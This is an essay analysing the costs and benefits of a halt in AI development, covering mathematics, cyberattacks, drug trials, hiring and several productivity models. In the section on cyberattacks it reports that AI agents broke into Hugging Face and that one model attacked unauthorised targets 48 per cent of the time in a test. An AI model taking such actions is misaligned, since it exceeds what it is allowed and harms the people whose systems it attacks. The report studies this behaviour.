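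The benefits outside mathematics will take longer. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) explains, and those became certain as soon as it was proved. But engineers could already have relied on the hypothesis, since nearly everyone believed it. The proof may contain new ideas that are useful elsewhere, but people have to understand it before they can use them, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that nobody fully does yet. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that mathematical AI could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but discoveries in those fields also take a long time to reach practical use.

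A serious weakness in an encryption method helps attackers from the day they learn of it, but organisations may take a decade to replace the method. In 2004, researchers broke MD5, a method for checking that a file is genuine. In 2012, investigators found that the spyware Flame had used the same kind of weakness to pass itself off as Microsoft software. One of ten open problems that OpenAI's Astra model solved last summer was in lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. A halt that postponed the discovery of a serious weakness would give organisations more time to switch, though it would help only those that used the time.

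### What existing models could still prove

A halt in AI development would not end AI mathematics, because nobody has tried existing models on most open problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), the first systematic test of ordinary models on a large set of minor open problems, used 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 per cent of them on a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 per cent of a random sample of 100 on a budget of $200 per conjecture. Each tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points to the share settled, with no sign of levelling off, and the newest models were only a few points ahead of the previous generation.

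Important problems are much harder. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. With $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the other four models solved none. The scores may understate the models' ability, because each proof had to be in Lean, and a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Still, the two tests together suggest that existing models could keep settling minor conjectures for years, while progress on the important ones depends much more on new models.

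More money and better software can partly make up for an older model. The *ProofCouncil* system produced correct solutions, up to minor corrections, to six of ten research problems in a public challenge, at about $350 per problem. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine problems that *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares. In *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a budget of $25 per problem to match what GPT-5.6 Sol achieved for less than $9. On a set of problems that was harder to exhaust, however, Gemini solved fewer problems than Sol even with three times the budget (81 at $113 per problem, compared with 90 at $38).

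The companies have not yet spent much on any one problem. The Decoder reports that the tokens for all ten of Astra's solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 each, at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model, and that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought the company could spend much more per problem. A hundred times as much would still be only $20,000 per solution. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the October results each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Mathematicians can also guide existing models themselves, as they did when Meta's Muse Spark helped them solve five open problems in an ordinary chat window. This kind of collaboration would also have a deployment lag, because mathematicians would have to learn how to divide the work.

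### Cyberattacks and fraud

Attackers can use AI without a long period of organisational change, so a halt would do little about the abilities they already have. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to the public in September, scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for the previous model (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). During testing, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the software's developers (The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*). OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as "critical" and restricted access to its more advanced security abilities.

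Such restrictions protect people only until somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model. A halt on training anything better than today's best model would still let other developers catch up with it, but it would let defenders catch up too.

Suppose that each new model can find a new set of software flaws. Defenders with early access need ten months to fix them and get the fixes installed, while attackers get an open-weight equivalent after four months. Attackers then have six months to exploit whatever remains unfixed. If a better model appears every six months, a new period of danger begins as soon as the last one ends. If releases stopped, the final period would end ten months after the last release. Some danger would remain, because some organisations would never install the fixes and programmers would keep writing new flaws. The danger from fraud would shrink more slowly, because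 a software fix can't stop people from believing a convincing voice on the telephone.

A halt can also leave people with a more dangerous model than they would otherwise have had. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks targets it is not allowed to. Without the safeguards used in its public version, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. If a halt had begun in August, companies would have kept using Sol, although further tuning might have improved its behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce.

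A halt would postpone the swarm of agents that Amodei fears, but existing models already make break-ins and fraud possible. How these effects balance depends on which danger is larger.

### Medicine

Finding a promising drug is only the first step in getting it to patients. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, calculated how long drugs spent at each later stage between 2011 and 2020.

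| Stage | Main question | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 trial | Is it safe in a small group of people? | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 trial | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 trial | Does it work in a large group, compared with a placebo or existing treatment? | 3.3 years |
| Official review | Should doctors be allowed to prescribe it? | 1.3 years |

Drugs that won approval took about ten and a half years to get there from the start of human trials, and only about 8 per cent of the drugs that entered trials were approved. Laboratory and animal work usually takes several years before that, and AI has shortened this stage most. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to having a candidate drug for a fatal lung disease. In 2025 it published results from a 71-patient trial, and it still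 had larger trials ahead.

Trials of a fixed length only postpone the effects of a halt, as in the fixed-lag model. If researchers find a drug two years later, patients get it two years later, though nobody would notice the delay for most of a decade. This holds even when trials are the slowest step, which people who think a halt would cause few deaths often point out.

The reply is stronger if good drug candidates are already waiting for the hospitals, money and willing patients that trials need. A halt could then pass without delaying any approvals. Even then, better models might improve the choice of candidates. Suppose 100 drugs a year can start trials and 8 of them are eventually approved. If a better model could pick candidates that succeed twice as often, the same number of trials would yield 16 approved drugs. A halt would mean eight fewer approvals, even though trials were the bottleneck.

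Trials can also go faster when governments want them to. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. The trials produced results quickly because so many people were catching the virus, and several companies and governments had paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Trials of a drug meant to slow ageing would be much harder to speed up, because researchers would have to wait to see whether people lived longer.

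### Bostrom's case against long delays

The best-known argument that delay would lead to more deaths is about AI far beyond today's systems. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) supposes that AI much more capable than people could cure disease and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting would mean deaths that such AI might have prevented, even if the AI itself is dangerous. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

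In the simplest version, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. If successful superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The best waiting time, in years, is

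t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). When the term in square brackets is below 1, waiting doesn't help. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, it is best to launch immediately at a starting risk of 5 per cent, after about eight months at 20 per cent, and after about nine years at 50 per cent. In more detailed versions, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the real system.

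The formula assumes that death rates fall immediately after launch. If everyone instead had to wait ten years after launch for trials and production, the best launch date would be only about a month later. The wait follows the launch whenever it happens, so it postpones the benefit but does little to reduce what is lost by launching later.

Bostrom accepts that trials would delay medical gains from AI that falls just short of this level, and doubts that such systems would quickly reduce death rates. Effective treatments for ageing would change the calculation greatly, even if they were some years away. In one example, people confident of getting them within five years might sensibly put off superintelligence for 50 years. Existing systems might help find such treatments, especially in a long halt, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely that is.

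The paper's conclusion also depends on whose lives count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Bostrom presents this as one perspective among several, and when he introduced the paper on a web forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. The critic Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and worries, at 58, about being killed by AI before he reaches 65.

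The effect of a shorter halt on more ordinary medicine is easier to estimate. If AI would eventually prevent a quarter of all deaths, delaying that by a year would result in about 15 million more deaths. This number is the same whether clinical trials take two years or ten, but it falls to zero if existing systems could have found the same treatments just as soon.

### Jobs and hiring

Office work is usually slow to change. Raghuram Rajan points out that AI has had success with the equations of fluid motion, while his own bank has yet to produce a chatbot that can sort out a problem with a transfer (Mint). The bank could do much of the remaining integration work during a halt in AI development. How quickly jobs disappear also depends on whether the bank replaces its workers or redesigns their jobs so that they can do more. Rajan thinks replacing them brings in money faster. If so, job losses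 could come before the larger gains in productivity.

Employers can stop hiring in a day. Suppose it costs a firm $20,000 to train a graduate, who then earns the firm $8,000 a year more than the graduate's pay. The firm needs two and a half years to get its money back. If it expects AI to take over the job in two years, it would lose $4,000 by hiring, so it doesn't hire, even though no existing model can do the job. If a halt in AI development convinces the firm that the job will last five years, hiring would gain it $20,000. A halt could therefore affect employment almost immediately by changing whether firms hire for jobs that AI can't yet do.

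The evidence so far predates the best models of 2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT came out.

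Both findings could be right. If employers mainly stop recruiting, people who already have jobs keep their pay and hours, while those looking for work don't get hired. But the American decline also came after a rise in interest rates and a slump in technology hiring. The researchers compared workers within the same firms to allow for this, which makes AI a more likely cause without proving it. It's also impossible to tell from payroll records whether AI was doing the graduates' work or managers merely expected that it soon would. If jobs were lost because of that expectation, a halt that changed it would quickly reverse the losses. Where AI already does the work, the jobs would stay lost, and a halt would mainly protect jobs that only a better model could do.

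Workers also plan ahead. A friend of Rajan's, a tenured mathematics professor, took a year off to study AI safety and now wonders whether the profession has a future, although no university has yet replaced its mathematicians with AI.

### Pausing only self-improvement

If different benefits depend on different things, a pause might be able to avoid delaying some of them. In September 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed stopping only the work that leads to AI improving itself. His rules would forbid using AI for AI research, chip design and AI-related coding, as well as training it in the long-range strategic skills it might need to take power. Companies could still develop specialised systems for biology, mathematics, chemistry and other sciences.

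Millidge claims that a selective pause could speed up other technology for a time. He thinks AI is good at whatever its developers build training data and exercises for, and that they are now putting enormous resources into automating their own research. During a selective pause, they could move people, money and chips into fields such as biology. Without one, he expects AI companies to outbid everyone else for computing power as they race to improve their models. He guesses that spending a frontier model's entire training budget on biology alone would make a model 10 to 100 times better at biology. He accepts that, in the long run, other fields would fall behind where self-improving AI would have taken them.

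AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much a specialised system can do. Recent results in mathematics are less encouraging for the proposal. AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind built for finding formal proofs, settled 9 per cent of the conjectures in Adamczewski's test, while Claude Opus 4.8, a general model with a few simple tools, settled 30 per cent at a similar cost. Opus was about three months newer, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving*, even a cheap general model with published weights, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 43 problems in a set where a specialised prover had solved 34. If models are good at science because of their general ability, a ban on improving that ability would harm science more than Millidge expects. In medicine, treatments developed with a better biology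 model would also still have to go through trials.

Millidge concedes that his pause would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs. Inspectors can look for big data centres, but under his pause they would have to keep checking which data and exercises went into every large model. Companies could justify training a model on AI research by arguing that it also makes the model better at biology, and end up with the kind of system the rules were meant to prevent. Formal mathematics would raise the same problem, since a model that writes millions of lines of Lean is also practising programming. Millidge replies that companies would have less reason to cheat, because they could still make a lot of money from AI in every other field.

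## Estimates with and without further progress

Some economists have estimated how much AI will add to productivity if the technology stays roughly as it is, and others have assumed that it improves. The difference between two such estimates roughly measures the productivity gains lost to a slowdown, but only if they rest on the same assumptions about everything else, including how quickly people adopt AI. As Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of advanced AI at Anthropic, points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

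### Acemoglu's formula and its inputs

One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who wrote *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. Acemoglu multiplied four numbers:

- the tasks that AI can affect account for 20 per cent of GDP;
- 23 per cent of them will be worth automating within ten years;
- AI cuts the cost of the labour in those tasks by 27 per cent on average;
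- labour makes up 53.5 per cent of the value that such work produces.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity would therefore be 0.66 per cent higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments used to estimate the cost saving had tested AI on fairly easy tasks.

The formula assumes that firms automate a task within ten years if that saves money, and otherwise leave it alone. The figure of 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, where many tasks were too small to repay the cost of building a system for them. A language model that an employee can open in a browser would probably repay its cost on more tasks. The cost saving is the average from two experiments with early language models, one on professional writing and the other on customer support.

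Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and estimated a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, their share of exposed tasks is three times Acemoglu's, their share of those tasks worth automating is more than twice as large, and their cost saving is about one and a half times as large. None of these differences is extreme, but multiplied together they raise the estimated effect from negligible to important.

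Anthropic made an even larger estimate in November 2025. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI, and concluded that Claude cut the time by about 80 per cent. They estimated that if the whole American economy came to use models of that generation over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and would end up about 20 per cent higher than it otherwise would have been.

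Anthropic's estimate comes closest to describing a halt in AI progress, because it explicitly leaves out better models. But Tamkin and McCrory assumed, rather than predicted, universal adoption. Claude's figures also leave out the time people spend checking and correcting its answers after the conversation ends. In January 2026, Anthropic allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, and the extra growth dropped to between 1 and 1.2 percentage points a year.

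The company's economists have since become more cautious. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September, which McCrory also worked on, uses field trials and the experience of leading firms for its new model. These suggest that a worker using AI gets through roughly 35 to 57 per cent more of a task in the same time, whereas an 80 per cent time saving means getting through five times as much.

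The table compares the inputs. In the September model's three scenarios, the saving applies to the whole cost of a task, and the figures are for the start of 2030.

| Estimate | Work that AI affects | Share of it done with AI | Saving | Productivity gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.12 points |
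| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.51 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.10 points |

To estimate how a slowdown would affect productivity, one has to change the rate of progress within a single model and keep the other inputs the same. Comparing estimates from different models can mislead. Aghion and Bunel's estimate, which doesn't depend on much further progress, is higher than the estimate for the substantial scenario, in which AI improves every year, so subtracting one from the other would suggest that a slowdown raises productivity.

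### Freezing AI within one model

The model by Korinek and colleagues is well suited to this, because it separates what AI can do from how much people use it. To a first approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is

0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. Of all the times that somebody performs one of those tasks, d is the fraction in which they use AI. The last term, a, is the saving each time, measured as a logarithm. In mid-2026, m is 0.14 and d is 0.10 in every scenario, while a is between 0.30 and 0.45.

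The scenarios are illustrative, and the paper assigns them no probabilities. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one.

Each step up from modest to extreme raises both ability and adoption, so the difference between two scenarios combines the effects of slower research and slower adoption. A fairer calculation holds m and a at their mid-2026 values and lets d rise as the scenario assumes, which represents a research halt that began in mid-2026 and did not affect adoption. The last three columns of the table use the approximate formula, which slightly overstates the gain in the extreme scenario.

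| Scenario | GDP growth in the year to 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 | Productivity gain by 2030 | Gain with AI frozen | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 11.9% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 2.1 |

In the substantial scenario, AI has raised productivity by about 0.3 per cent by mid-2026. If models stop improving then, the gain still quadruples by 2030, because people use AI for four times as large a share of the work it affects. This is the continued growth that Mollick and Newman predict. But the larger gain is only 36 per cent of what it would have been with better models, and the economy would have reached it by the spring of 2028 if progress had continued. Three and a half years without progress therefore delay AI's contribution by a little over a year and a half.

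The estimated harms are also smaller without further progress. In the extreme scenario, employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs falls by 21.5 per cent between mid-2026 and 2030. Putting the frozen values into the model's equations gives a fall of about 4 per cent.

Most of the productivity loss comes late, as in the simple models of a deployment lag. In the substantial scenario, the halt reduces productivity by about a third of one per cent by the start of 2028, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. Two years later, the reduction is about 2 per cent.

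These results depend on adoption continuing as it would have without the halt. The paper sets d separately from m, but some firms may be waiting for better models. If, without those models, adoption in the substantial scenario rose only to 20 per cent, as in the modest one, the gain by 2030 would be 0.6 per cent, or 18 per cent of the gain without the halt.

The frozen figures could also be far too low because of how the researchers measured m. They started from the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly, and gave a task half weight if Claude only assists. Tasks that Claude could do but hardly anyone gives it count as zero. The data are also from late 2025, before the best current models came out. So some of the rise in m by 2030 in the scenarios could come from people finding new uses for existing systems.

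The substantial scenario assumes that AI affects 30 per cent of tasks in 2030, the middle of the range that raters judged feasible for language models in a study published in 2024. If existing models can already do all of those tasks, and only the saving per task is held fixed, the gain by 2030 is 2.5 per cent, or 78 per cent of the baseline gain.

| Effect of the halt in the substantial scenario | Productivity gain by 2030 | Share of baseline |
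|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3.2% | 100% |
| Existing models can do all the work expected by 2030 | 2.5% | 78% |
| AI gains no new tasks, adoption unaffected | 1.2% | 36% |
| AI gains no new tasks, adoption slows | 0.6% | 18% |

A single scenario is therefore consistent with anything from a fairly small loss to the loss of most of the gain, depending on the size of the capability overhang. That size is as hard to measure here as in surveys and benchmarks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* has an interactive version where readers can enter other values.

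The model probably understates the loss from a long halt. It stops at 2030, when growth in the extreme scenario is still speeding up, and it leaves out advances in robotics. It also leaves out most of the feedback by which AI speeds up research that improves AI, so even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. The model also omits catastrophes, which a halt might prevent, and financial crises, which a halt might cause.

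### What economists expect from slow and rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. It also surveyed people who work in AI companies and AI policy, forecasters with good track records, and members of the public.

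In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, adds that such systems could do the work of highly competent chief executives. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

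The slow scenario assumes some further progress, but the best models already come close to the programming ability it describes. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for AI that improves little from now on, at least for office work. The scenario also includes robots that unload dishwashers, which current AI has not come close to matching.

These are the economists' median forecasts:

| Forecast | Slow, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Slow, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
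|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity, per year | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |

Over five years, the difference in growth would make workers about 6 per cent more productive under rapid progress than under slow progress. By 2050, the gap would be nearly 50 per cent if growth changed steadily between the two dates. The median forecast for GDP growth in 2050 is 3.5 per cent a year with rapid progress and, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, 2 per cent with slow progress. Rapid progress would also reduce the labour force in 2030 by about six million people, some of whom would have lost their jobs to AI.

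The survey is especially relevant to the third premise, that putting AI to use doesn't need better models, because it separated adoption from capability. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described only what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration might delay its use. In their written reasons for expecting modest growth, the economists mentioned slow and uneven diffusion most often. Yet they expected people to use AI for three times as many working hours in 2030 if progress was rapid. So the typical economist in the survey thinks that diffusion is slow but depends heavily on better models.

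The American public seems to expect limited adoption to hold AI back as well. In August, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults. The median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would match a professional at six of eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, but that people would use it for only 40 per cent of the work it could do.

A slowdown would reduce productivity growth by less than the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts, because economists gave rapid progress only a 14 per cent chance on average, compared with 47 per cent for moderate progress and 39 per cent for slow progress. Weighting the median productivity forecasts by these chances gives growth of 2.4 per cent a year to 2030, compared with 2.0 per cent under slow progress. A slowdown that guaranteed the slow scenario would therefore lower growth by about 0.4 points a year, leaving output per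 hour about 2 per cent lower after five years. However, the median economist's overall forecast was also 2.0 per cent, which would imply no loss by 2030. The two estimates differ because medians for separate questions need not be consistent with each other, and because small differences disappear when people answer in round numbers.

These comparisons also have a more basic weakness, which is that a world with slow AI progress may differ from one with rapid progress in many other ways. Karger and colleagues warn against treating the gap as the effect of AI's abilities alone. Respondents may have pictured slow progress as the result of methods that had stopped working and investors who had lost interest, rather than an agreed limit on pace.

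Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed about growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not resolve the disagreement either, since two economists could agree on which models a halt would prevent and still disagree about whether losing them mattered.

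### Why better models might add less than expected

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think a capabilities explosion is already happening. But they doubt it will bring the annual growth of 10 per cent or more that many people in the industry predict. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Moll has bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

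They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. If machines could do all the work, an economy could grow by building more machines, without waiting for more workers. But several things would have to be true at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on personal services or scarce land. Firms would need customers for the extra output and reasons to invest. AI would have to speed up research enormously, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little economic damage. If any of these conditions fails, better models add less to growth, so slowing their development reduces growth by less.

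Even without double-digit growth, a long slowdown could be costly. At 4.7 per cent a year, an economy doubles in 15 years, whereas at 2 per cent it grows by about 35 per cent. If a slowdown held growth at 2 per cent for those 15 years, people would end up about a third poorer than on Moll and Imas's baseline. Existing systems would presumably add something to the 2 per cent, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

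The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a more formal argument for expecting less, based on what they call weak links. Producing almost anything requires many tasks, and the ones that remain slow and expensive limit total output. Even if an architect can draw up plans in a second, the builder must still wait for the concrete to set. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that, by their calculations, output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

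A simplified version of the model by Korinek and colleagues, which Jones also helped to write, shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that AI reduces the cost of some tasks to a fraction c of what it was, and that those tasks used to account for a share x of all spending. If people can substitute only to a limited extent between tasks, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − x + x√c)²

If AI halves the cost of a fifth of all work, output rises by 13 per cent. Cutting the cost by nine-tenths raises output by 34 per cent, and making the work free raises it by 56 per cent, which is the most AI can add by improving at that fifth. If AI instead halves the cost of two-fifths of all work, output rises by 28 per cent, and the maximum gain is 178 per cent.

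The loss from a slowdown therefore depends on what the missing models would have been good at. The loss is limited if they would mostly have been better at work that AI already does cheaply and well, but it could be several times as large if they would have taken on work that AI can't yet do. The steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests that recent progress has at least partly extended AI to new work, since agents can now complete whole projects that they used to fail.

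Dominic Coey thinks that Jones and Tonetti describe the past well but won't persuade AI optimists. In their model, new ideas raise productivity in every task, but real companies have strong reasons to aim research at bottlenecks. The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, because it lumps ideas about AI together with all others. Jones and Tonetti fitted it to more than 40 years of data, and AI may be changing the relationships they measured, for instance by helping scientists combine earlier work.

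Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. Where people and AI do a task together, better AI could also make the person faster at the bottleneck. Coey concedes that such changes are much easier to propose than to model, so the reply contains no growth figure to compare with the 4 per cent.

Most of these objections raise the estimated loss from a slowdown, because they describe things that future AI might do. But some apply to existing systems: during a halt, engineers could still use today's models to work on bottlenecks, and companies could run more copies of a coding agent as chips became cheaper. If Coey is right about this, AI would do more than Jones and Tonetti's figures imply even after a halt.

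### The suspensions of 2026

For some weeks in 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restrictions limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These episodes are the closest thing to a real test of going without the newest models, but nobody appears to have measured what users lost as a result. Ramp recorded a small share of business use for Fable 5 in July, but that doesn't show how much users would lose without it, since a high price, a recent release and limited availability could each hold down a model's share.

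Even a good measurement of a suspension's effects would be weak evidence about the effects of slower research. When a model is suspended, people who have built it into their work have to switch tools at short notice, rewrite instructions and repeat tests. None of this happens when a new model arrives later than it might have. In that respect, a suspension would make better models look more valuable than they are.

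In other respects it would make them look less valuable. Users could fall back on the previous model, which was only slightly worse, and put off their hardest tasks until the new one returned. AI companies could continue their research in the meantime, so later models may not have been delayed. A few weeks is also too short for a firm to abandon a plan to reorganise, or for graduates to choose a different career.

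Suppose a new model comes out every two months, and each is worth one unit a week more to a firm than the one before. If one model is suspended for four weeks, the firm loses four units. If research stops for four weeks instead, every later model arrives four weeks late. The firm loses four units on each, or 24 units on the six models due in a year, and the losses continue for as long as new models keep coming.

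Researchers could still use the suspensions to answer the narrower question of how much the newest model adds for people who already use AI heavily. They could compare firms that relied on Fable 5 with similar firms that used a rival's model, before, during and after the interruption. If the Fable users finished just as much work during those weeks, the newest model was adding little to their output at the time. If their work slowed and then recovered, the size of the dip, adjusted for the disruption of switching models, would roughly measure the value of a single step of progress.
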